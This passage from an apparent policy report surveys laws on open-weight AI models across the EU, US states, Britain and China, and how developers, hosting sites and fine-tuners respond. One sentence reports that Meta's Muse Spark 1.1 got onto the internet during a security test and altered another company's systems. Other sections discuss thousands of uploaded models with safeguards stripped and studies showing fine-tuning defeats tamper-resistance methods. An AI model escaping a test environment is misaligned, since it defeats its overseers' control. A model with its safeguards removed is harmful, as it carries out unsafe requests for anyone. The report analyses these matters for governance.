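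National authorities handle much of the enforcement against AI systems, and many were slow to prepare. EU countries had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be its contact for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation,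 but only from the large developers.

Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, so a large company can't avoid the act's reporting requirements by giving its model away. But the act doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model, as long as the developer publishes a safety plan and follows it. The plan must cover the security of unreleased weights, a requirement that no longer applies once the company publishes them. A student who fine-tunes the model falls below the act's computing threshold, because it counts only the computing she did herself.

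New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this clause. It would have been the most important clause for open weights, because the developer no longer controls every copy after release.

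California's AI Transparency Act applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must embed hidden marks in the output. Makers who license their systems must require licensees to keep the marking feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A normal open-source licence gives the developer no general power to revoke it, so the revocation requirement is very hard to reconcile with publishing weights. The September 2026 amendments may have softened this requirement.

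### Federal rules in the United States

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The rule did not apply to published weights, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. In May, two days before companies were due to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

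In the 1990s, the US government controlled the export of published encryption software, though its rules generally exempted other published software. In 2025, officials could have controlled published weights in the same way but chose not to. As a result, a company needed a licence to send unpublished weights to its own office abroad, but not to post similar weights online.

In 2026 the Trump administration began a voluntary safety review of advanced models before release. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy wrote in August that it apparently excluded open-weight models (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). The review carries no formal penalty, although MacCarthy thinks the threat of export controls or other intervention makes it voluntary in name only.

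He points to Meta to show how strange the exclusion is. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, which would apparently exempt that version from the review.

People who defend the exclusion argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too. That is true, but only a closed model's developer can watch customers' fine-tuning and close their accounts. A better reply is that reviewers could test the model with its safeguards removed and learn what the public was about to get while there was still time to delay the release.

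### Britain and China

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. As introduced, the bill protects hosts that don't know what they are storing. It is unclear whether the offence is in force yet.

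The British offence has no computing threshold. A fine-tuner who adapts an image model for this purpose on a home computer commits it, even though the work would be far too small to count under the EU's one-third rule. Having the file is enough to commit the offence. The original developer of a general image model is at much less legal risk because it didn't make the model for that use.

China mainly regulates services. Its *Interim Measures* on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images or other content, including through a programming interface. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, stop the generation of illegal content and correct the model when they find any. If their service could influence public opinion, they must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.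 Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

The measures exclude research and development that the developer doesn't offer to the Chinese public. Moonshot therefore needs approval to run its Kimi chatbot in China, but whether it needs approval to publish the weights is less clear. Anyone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in Shanghai has the same duties as Moonshot. Authorities can issue warnings, suspend a service or impose penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws. They can also block foreign services that don't comply.

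### Which duties need control over the copies

A developer can write a copyright policy or test a model before anyone downloads it, but has little control over copies that people have already downloaded. Duties that continue after release therefore depend on how the law treats those copies.

| Who | What triggers the duty | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Needs control over downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
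| Developer of an ordinary open model (EU) | More than about 10²³ operations | Copyright policy, training summary | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No |
| Developer of a systemic-risk model (EU) | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents, security | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, for reducing risks after release and for withdrawal |
| Fine-tuner (EU) | More than a third of the original computing | A provider's duties, for the changes only | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Only if the model poses systemic risk |
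| Provider of an image, video or audio system (EU) | Intended or foreseeable production of banned material | Safeguards, correcting misuse | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Partly, depending on how it was released |
| Deployer (EU) | Using a system to make banned material | Not doing so | €35 million or 7% of turnover | No |
| Model hub (California, from 2027) | Knowingly offering a generator that doesn't mark its output | Not offering it | Unclear | No, only over its own site |
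| Large developer (California, SB 53) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Risk plan, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Partly, for learning of incidents |
| Large developer (New York, from 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with 72 hours to report | $1 million, then $3 million | Partly, for learning of incidents |
| Maker of a popular generator (California) | More than a million monthly users | Marking output, revoking licences | $5,000 per violation per day | Yes |
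| Anyone (UK bill) | Making, possessing or supplying a generator for child abuse images | Not doing so | Five years in prison | No |
| Public AI service (China) | Offering generated content to the public | Content controls, registration, labels | Suspension and other penalties | No, only over its own service |

The EU's power to order a model off the market shows the difficulty best. If the Lyon company later released a much larger model and the Commission ordered its withdrawal, the company could delete the weights from Hugging Face and stop issuing updates. But the student would still have her copy, and the order would not be addressed to her.

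Security duties cause less trouble because regulators have largely accepted that they end when the developer publishes the model's weights. For example, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires developers to protect weights from theft only until then.

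## How model developers, hosting sites and fine-tuners have responded so far

Much of the evidence on how AI developers respond to mandates comes from Meta, which has published open-weight models since 2023 and has often argued with European regulators. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. A spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024). Meta was probably more worried about privacy law than about the AI Act. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that it feared privacy penalties because regulators had warned that its training on Facebook data might be illegal. Llama 3.1, which handles only text, stayed available.

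### Meta's partial withdrawal from Europe

Meta carried out its decision through the licence. The Llama 4 clause, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB (a public catalogue of licence texts), grants no rights in the multimodal models to people who live in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans may still use products that others build with the models. Under the clause, as Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains it, a Californian company can build the models into an app and sell it in Munich, and its engineers in Munich can write the app. But those engineers can't use the models for personal projects, and a Munich start-up can't build on them at all.

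This is withdrawal through licence terms, like MidnightBSD's exclusion of Californians. It also means that Llama isn't open source, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum complained in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Meta did more than MidnightBSD to enforce its clause. When Llama 3.2 came out, Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal models displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU. Hugging Face lets uploaders gate a model, so that people must log in and accept conditions, or wait for approval, before downloading it. But the licence allows redistribution, so anyone who passed the gate could post an ungated copy elsewhere.

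The clause denying Meta's models to European programmers probably does not take the company out of the EU market for the purposes of the AI Act. To pass a provider's duties on to its customers, Meta would have had to clearly exclude the EU, but it expressly lets foreign companies sell products built on Llama there. Meta may therefore still have those duties itself.

### Who signed the code of practice

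In July 2025 Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, so declining to sign it is not refusal in the sense that applies to Omarchy. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the act, and can expect more inspections.

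Meta has done at least part of that. Its Irish subsidiary issued the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that the act requires for Muse Spark, a closed model released in April. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by an AI accountability lab in Dublin, scored the summary at 72% for transparency but only 48% for usefulness, which looks like minimal compliance.

By September 2026, the full code had 21 signatories, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Several of them publish weights, including Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which make many of the strongest open-weight models, had not signed.

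Signing commits some of these companies to very little. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and a company can sign because of its large closed models while publishing the weights of much smaller ones.

### What developers publish about their safety tests

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks, roughly as an attacker would, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed, as OpenAI had assumed they would when it ran the test.

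Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the results by its own framework, and that comparison with existing models sets a standard that shifts as new models come out. If each developer may match the models already released, no developer ever has to stop. OpenAI also could not undo the release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that OpenAI reversed a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but couldn't have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people download more than three million times a month.

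DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. DeepSeek did describe safety tests in its paper on the R1 model, but Nature published the paper in September 2025, eight months after people began downloading R1.

Meta returned to open weights on 15 October 2026 with an 816-billion-parameter model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework. Meta published some results with the model and promised a full evaluation report later. The announcement stresses how strong the safeguards are but doesn't report what the model can do without them.

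Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). In September it had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, so if Meta trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens, it would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold and lose the open-source exemption. The commercial limits in its licence probably rule out the exemption anyway.

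Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of developers in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They read the *model cards*, the pages on which developers describe their models, for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two models had a card, and 376 cards had fields about safety. They also counted terms from a US government list of AI risks. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of these terms than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, while those for DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss ranged from sparse to detailed.

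This is a rough measure, since a long warning scores as well as a real test. Many safety sections contained only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no explanation of how anyone had checked. More popular models were no better documented, so developers don't seem to face much pressure from users.

Only 106 of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Counting Qwen's 96 models would raise the share from 21% to 40%, but few people who download Qwen are likely to know the policy exists. The policy may not bind them anyway, because most Qwen models have a standard open-source licence that permits every use.

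### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai is an American hub for image models and small add-ons that teach a model to imitate a particular person or style. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files there, of which 33,804 carried a flag showing they imitated a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) searched for the label "celebrity" and found just over 34,000 models, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Ninety-seven of the 100 most popular depicted identifiable women.

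In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people because its card processor was cutting it off and the payment companies it hoped to use instead wanted those models removed. No law required so broad a ban. Two months later, Civitai responded to Britain's Online Safety Act by blocking British visitors. Pressure from payment companies therefore changed what the site offered everywhere, whereas the law led it to withdraw from one country.

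About 5,000 of the banned models, around one in seven of those Civitai had hosted, turned up on Hugging Face, according to reporting cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. Others may be on sites that nobody has searched, and after 15 million downloads there must be many private copies. But Civitai had offered a searchable catalogue and a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. Scattered copies are harder to find, so the ban probably put off some casual users, much as the loss of Tornado Cash's website did, though nobody seems to have measured the ban's effect.

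Hugging Face also forbids material that enables harassment or sexual images of people without their consent, but it is more tolerant of language models without safeguards. It depends heavily on users to report violations because the site is far too large for its staff to inspect every upload. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025.

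### Models with their safeguards removed

Publishing a modified model without its safeguards is forking, and AI has far more examples of it than of any other response. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), researchers at the company 10a Labs, produced one of the most detailed counts in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They searched Hugging Face for telltale words in several languages and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They then used GPT-5 to classify 17,727 candidate models from January 2024 to early March 2026.

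GPT-5 identified 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on home computers. The rest were merged models, harmful datasets and false hits. No human checked a sample of the classifications, so the error rate is unknown. Garcia and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, in which 8,608 such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

New originals appeared at about 89 a month until November 2025, when the work became much easier, and at about 338 a month afterwards. That is many more than systemd's critics have produced, but the study's models and copies together make up less than 1% of the total on Hugging Face. Many of the models in the study are also weak. The most common size was between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop and about a hundredth of the size of Muse Spark Open. The count is a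 much better measure of how readily people remove safeguards than of how many dangerous models are in circulation.

People also use such models for different purposes. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended them. The same classifier labelled a quarter of the programs explicitly malicious, and the largest group overall was general chatbots.

The researchers argue that taking down an original achieves little because the copies survive, but their main example supports this less well than their numbers do. An account that had made 936 of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that its models persist as copies elsewhere, but don't report how many. By their figures, the disappearance removed 11% of the compressed copies at once. People could probably replace them, since most of the originals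 came from other accounts.

### What happens to licences and notices

The usual open-source licences require only that people who share the work keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. To check whether people do, Jewitt and colleagues selected models that had at least one "like", listed their training data, and were used in a GitHub program with at least one star. Of these, 4,077 were labelled with one of three common licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) and were linked to a dataset and a program that also had one of these labels. The researchers then used software to search the relevant files for the licence text and a copyright notice.

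| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Programs on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large companies did no better. Of the models and datasets from 15 of the best-known organisations on Hugging Face, 1.5% had both. Even among 2,104 programs that used models with everything they should have, only 121 kept the model's notice.

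Jewitt and colleagues did not compare fine-tuned models with the models they came from, so the share of fine-tuners who keep the original's documents is unknown. But it can't be high for licence texts, because a fine-tuner can't pass on a file that the original developer never supplied. About 30% of all models on Hugging Face name the model they derive from. Many of the others may be originals, so this figure doesn't show how many fine-tuners hide their source or forget to name it. No comparable figure exists for safety documents either.

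Most of this is probably carelessness. GitHub presents a project as a list of files, and programmers expect to see one called LICENSE. Hugging Face asks for a licence label on the model card, and most people provide nothing more. Still, this is a poor sign for any mandate that relies on documents being passed on with a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of how licence terms change along the chain, advises rights holders to also use contracts or gated access.

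### Relocation, refusal and lawsuits

No prominent developer of open-weight models has moved abroad to escape an AI law. Fine-tuners have little reason to move, since they can download models from any country. Models of Chinese origin made up 1% of new entries in Garcia and colleagues' data in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed near half since. The researchers attribute the rise to Qwen's popularity, and it doesn't show that anyone was avoiding American or European rules. People moved the celebrity models between two hosts, mainly to get around a company's policy.

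Public refusal to comply is also hard to find. No developer of a leading open model has said it will ignore a law that applies to it, as Omarchy's founder did. Anonymous uploaders may break the law without saying so. The EU's bans on AI systems that make abusive sexual images are only days old, so it is too early to tell how many uploaders will ignore them.

Companies have gone to court over AI laws, but for reasons that have little to do with open weights. In December 2025, for example, xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. No individual has won a ruling that publishing weights is protected speech, as Bernstein did for encryption source code.

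### A crowd with a few busy accounts

People who publish modified models have no equivalent of Debian's constitution, elected leader or shared licence rules. Garcia and colleagues found at least 1,055 accounts that had made models without safeguards, and 61% of them had published just one. On Civitai, almost half the people who had shared a celebrity model had shared only one. They don't need to organise, because a modified model keeps working without maintenance, unlike Jeffrey Sardina's systemd fork, which he has to update every week.

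Just 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, and three made 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest of those three describes itself as a team and takes requests in public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Another group, with some 4,000 members, converts models for Apple computers. Like Debian's packagers, these groups make other people's work easier to install. But Debian packagers have to follow the project's policies, and other developers can overrule those who don't. Garcia and colleagues saw no explicit coordination between the people who make the models and those who copy them.

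So fine-tuners are mostly unconnected individuals, with a few small communities among them, and many of their habits come from the hosting sites. An official who wanted them to keep safety documents would have trouble finding anyone who could represent them. Changing Hugging Face's upload form might do more. If the site copied the original model's licence and safety information onto every model that named its source, careless uploaders would comply automatically, though those who wanted to hide the source could still leave it blank.

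Sending notices is easier than the number of accounts suggests, because roughly 400 accounts made more than four-fifths of the 3,471 original models. Hugging Face could write to all of them in a day. The other 640 or so accounts made one model each, and people who uploaded theirs two years ago may never see the message. A regulator would need the site's help, since many uploaders use pseudonyms.

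Negotiation is the hardest response because it requires someone who can make promises for others. While the EU was drafting its Cyber Resilience Act, foundations could explain which duties they could carry out, and Debian's developers could vote on a common position. Nobody can promise, in return for an exemption, that fine-tuners will keep safety documents. Hosts can bargain, but their interests differ from their uploaders'. Civitai, for example, banned celebrity models when it needed a new payment company.

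A few businesses would be easier for regulators to deal with. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that rarely refuses requests. It is an identifiable company with customers, and it could agree to change the model or stop offering it. But by the time Garcia and colleagues looked, other people had already posted 73 copies on Hugging Face.

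## Whether the comparison between source code and model weights holds

The 73 copies of Venice.ai's model on Hugging Face look a lot like the copies of PGP that spread around the world after 1991. It is tempting to conclude that governments will have no more luck with open-weight models than they had with encryption. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.
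2. Anyone can modify a copy cheaply.
3. No single party is responsible for the models in circulation.
4. If a regulated party withdraws a model, volunteers can replace it.
5. Publishing weights is protected speech.
6. Therefore mandates on open-weight models will fail, as mandates on encryption did.

The claims about copying and modification are largely true, and modification is even easier for models than for software. The claims about responsibility, replacement and speech are much weaker, and the argument depends most on the claim about replacement.

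### How long it takes to copy a model

If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up 4 bits, the arithmetic for a connection of 100 megabits per second is:

10¹² × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits = 500 gigabytes

4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 40,000 seconds ≈ 11 hours

In 1995, somebody with a fast home modem (28.8 kilobits per second) would also have needed roughly eleven hours to download the 150 megabytes of page images that Hortmann's students made from the PGP book. Both the files and connection speeds have since increased more than 3,000-fold.

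Some real models are larger. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It would take about 35 hours to download at the same speed and fit on a 2-terabyte drive.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". These models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Debian can send a security fix to every computer that checks for updates, but a correction to an open-weight model reaches users only if the people who built on the model adopt it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point about corrections in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide that the Beijing organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models.

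Someone who has a copy of a model's weights may still be unable to use it. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, whereas PGP ran on any home computer. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

The need for chips may not remain a barrier for long. When Willison wrote, seven companies were already renting out access to Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, so users didn't need their own chips. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

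The inability to recall a release is also irrelevant to a mandate that applies before publication. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last, so it could have withheld them at any time before that final step.

### A modified model needs no upkeep

Unlike Sardina's systemd fork, a fine-tuned model keeps working without maintenance. If someone removes Kimi K3's safeguards today, the modified model will be just as capable in 2030.

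A modified copy of an open model falls further behind with each new release. The best open models already trail the best closed ones, and the lag may be longer than public tests show. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, where developers can't have trained on the answers.

How much this matters depends on the harm. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders repair the flaws it can find, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless just because a better model exists.

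Developers want safeguards that survive modification, but the results so far are poor. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen methods and tested six of them on four fairly small models by continuing harmful fine-tuning for longer than usual. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. The methods had some benefit, since one kept harmfulness low throughout on one model and, in some runs, the fine-tuning also damaged the model's general abilities. Most of the time, however, they only delayed the increase in harmfulness.

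A developer must choose a defence before release, while an attacker can see the finished model and decide how long to keep attacking it. This gives the attacker an advantage that is hard to overcome. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make safeguards harder to remove. There is no accepted way to measure how much harder a given method makes this. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit meant to provide one, notes that independent testers have found these methods far less resistant to tampering than their inventors reported.

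A more promising idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available. Casper and colleagues are more guarded, because filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of science, but not when the developer tries to remove a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful questions. One attempt at filtering with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model may also use dangerous information effectively if a user supplies it.

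*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges even the successes. Its experiments gave an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance to retraining as a filtered one, using few resources and changing only how the model's parameters were represented. If the result holds up, the missing knowledge was not what made the filtered model hard to retrain. Filtering might still be worthwhile, since it limits what the model can do as released, but a regulator couldn't treat it as a guarantee against retraining.

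Fine-tuning the largest models takes equipment and skill that few people have, but Tse and colleagues point out that a single professional group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed, which suggests that many people are willing to make and share them.

### Few organisations make base models

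Casper and colleagues observe that many people in several countries may modify a model before it causes harm, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. But nearly all of these modified models derive from an original, or *base*, model that a company trained.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. The list includes closed models, and it isn't exhaustive because Epoch AI compiles it by hand. Still, it would be hard to attribute the software in Debian to so few organizations.

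The open-weight market has more developers, but users concentrate on a few of them. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, describes adoption as "brutally concentrated". Alibaba's Qwen models alone made up almost a fifth of Chae and colleagues' sample.

These companies also keep some legal rights over what they release. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any business that sells access to models, and whose corporate group earns more than $20 million in a year, to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot could sue a large cloud company that ignored this requirement, but it has little chance of finding an individual who broke the licence. Licences also do little to restrain governments. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

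A regulator usually knows who made the base model but may not be able to do much about it. Thirty of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's count came from China, and a fine from California or the EU matters to a Chinese developer only if it has business to lose in that jurisdiction. In Debian's case, nobody could identify a responsible party, whereas the developer of an open-weight model is often known but based in another country.

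### What volunteers can't rebuild

When American companies couldn't export strong encryption, programmers elsewhere wrote their own. The methods were public, and a competent programmer could turn them into working code on an ordinary computer. If every copy of PGP had vanished, a small group could have written a replacement.

Nobody can do this with a frontier model. *The price of the frontier*, a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026, shows that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of inflation-adjusted dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept rising at the same rate. It also estimated that researchers and other development staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost.

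Before the final training run, developers pay for experiments, artificial training data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on computing for research and development. Two of the companies had just disclosed their totals in order to sell shares in Hong Kong.

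| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

Each row covers several models, and the shares are uncertain because the companies don't publish what individual runs cost.

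Some reported figures are much lower. DeepSeek's V3 model reportedly cost $5.6 million to train (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and press reports gave $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking. A popular volunteer project might conceivably raise $4.6 million if 92,000 people gave $50 each. But Moonshot's chief executive said that the $4.6 million was "not an official number" and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost, according to *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025). If the final run accounted for between 9.6% and 22.6% of the computing, as at the three companies above, the total computing bill would be $20 million to $48 million, excluding salaries.

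Denain and Wu suggest that latecomers may waste less on experiments by copying what worked for their rivals. MiniMax's figures fit that idea but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Copying is also harder when developers don't disclose how they trained their models. In Stanford HAI's count, 80 of the 95 notable models came without their training code, and only four came with code under an open-source licence.

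The best counterexample is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Stanford HAI reports that it matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Those results don't establish that the two models are equally capable overall, but they show that an organisation doesn't have to be a technology giant to train a useful model. Still, the institute has paid researchers and a large computing budget, so it is closer to the Linux Foundation than to a small group of volunteers.

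Volunteers can still host, compress and fine-tune a model for years after its developer loses interest, but they can't train the next one. If every company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the existing models would remain available, but much stronger ones would stop appearing.

A more realistic worry is that another company would step in. If an American law led Meta to keep its models closed, people could use Chinese models such as Kimi, Qwen or GLM. Foreign programmers similarly made American encryption controls look pointless, and no agreement between two governments could have stopped people from writing ciphers. But far fewer countries could do for AI models what Canada did for encryption. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. A rule that both countries enforced would cover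 nearly everyone able to train a frontier model.

### Whether weights are speech

US courts have sometimes protected source code as speech, most famously in Bernstein v. Department of Justice. In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a submission to the US government warning that export controls on published model weights might raise the same First Amendment problem and hinder scientific discussion.

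Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, gives the fullest reply. He teaches law at the University of Minnesota, and generally favours open models. His argument runs as follows:

1. Courts protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another.
2. A file of weights is a list of billions of numbers, which even an expert can't understand by reading.
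3. People mostly use weights to make a computer run the model.
4. Publishing them is therefore closer to distributing a machine than to speaking.

On this view, the fact that people can learn something from weights doesn't make sharing them speech. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock, but that doesn't make selling locks speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise argue that sharing weights is conduct.

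One objection is that raw scientific data are just as unreadable, and the First Amendment may well protect them. Rozenshtein answers that data describe the world, while people mainly use weights to run a program. This is persuasive for someone who downloads a chatbot, but less so for researchers who study the weights to learn how a model works and share them for that purpose, much as astronomers share measurements. A court could protect sharing among researchers without giving a company the right to publish the same file to everyone.

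He allows two exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model at all, though he notes that most people use AI through a company's servers. Publishing weights to protest regulation would count as expression, but the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message, as long as the restriction went no further than necessary.

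Supporters of First Amendment protection often start from what models produce. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) makes a related case about Anthropic, which writes a "constitution" of values and trains its Claude models to follow it. If choosing a model's values is expression, someone who strips out its safeguards could claim to be expressing something too, which may be why judges will be wary of the argument. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes a federal judge in Florida who, in a 2025 case about a chatbot, was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech.

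No court seems to have ruled on model weights. The nearest decision is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who aren't licensed gun manufacturers, and the company sued.

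On 12 February 2026 the court held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed lost because it hadn't explained what its various files were or how people used them to communicate. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add those facts, but it declined. The ruling therefore means that code isn't automatically speech, but it leaves open whether gun files are protected.

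A developer of open-weight models could therefore describe in detail how scientists study and discuss its weights. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of having their code protected as speech, depending on how expressive judges find it. Rozenshtein's description of weights would make that protection difficult to get for a general release.

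The law may change soon. In a petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) argue that the appeals courts now disagree, and ask whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December, the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

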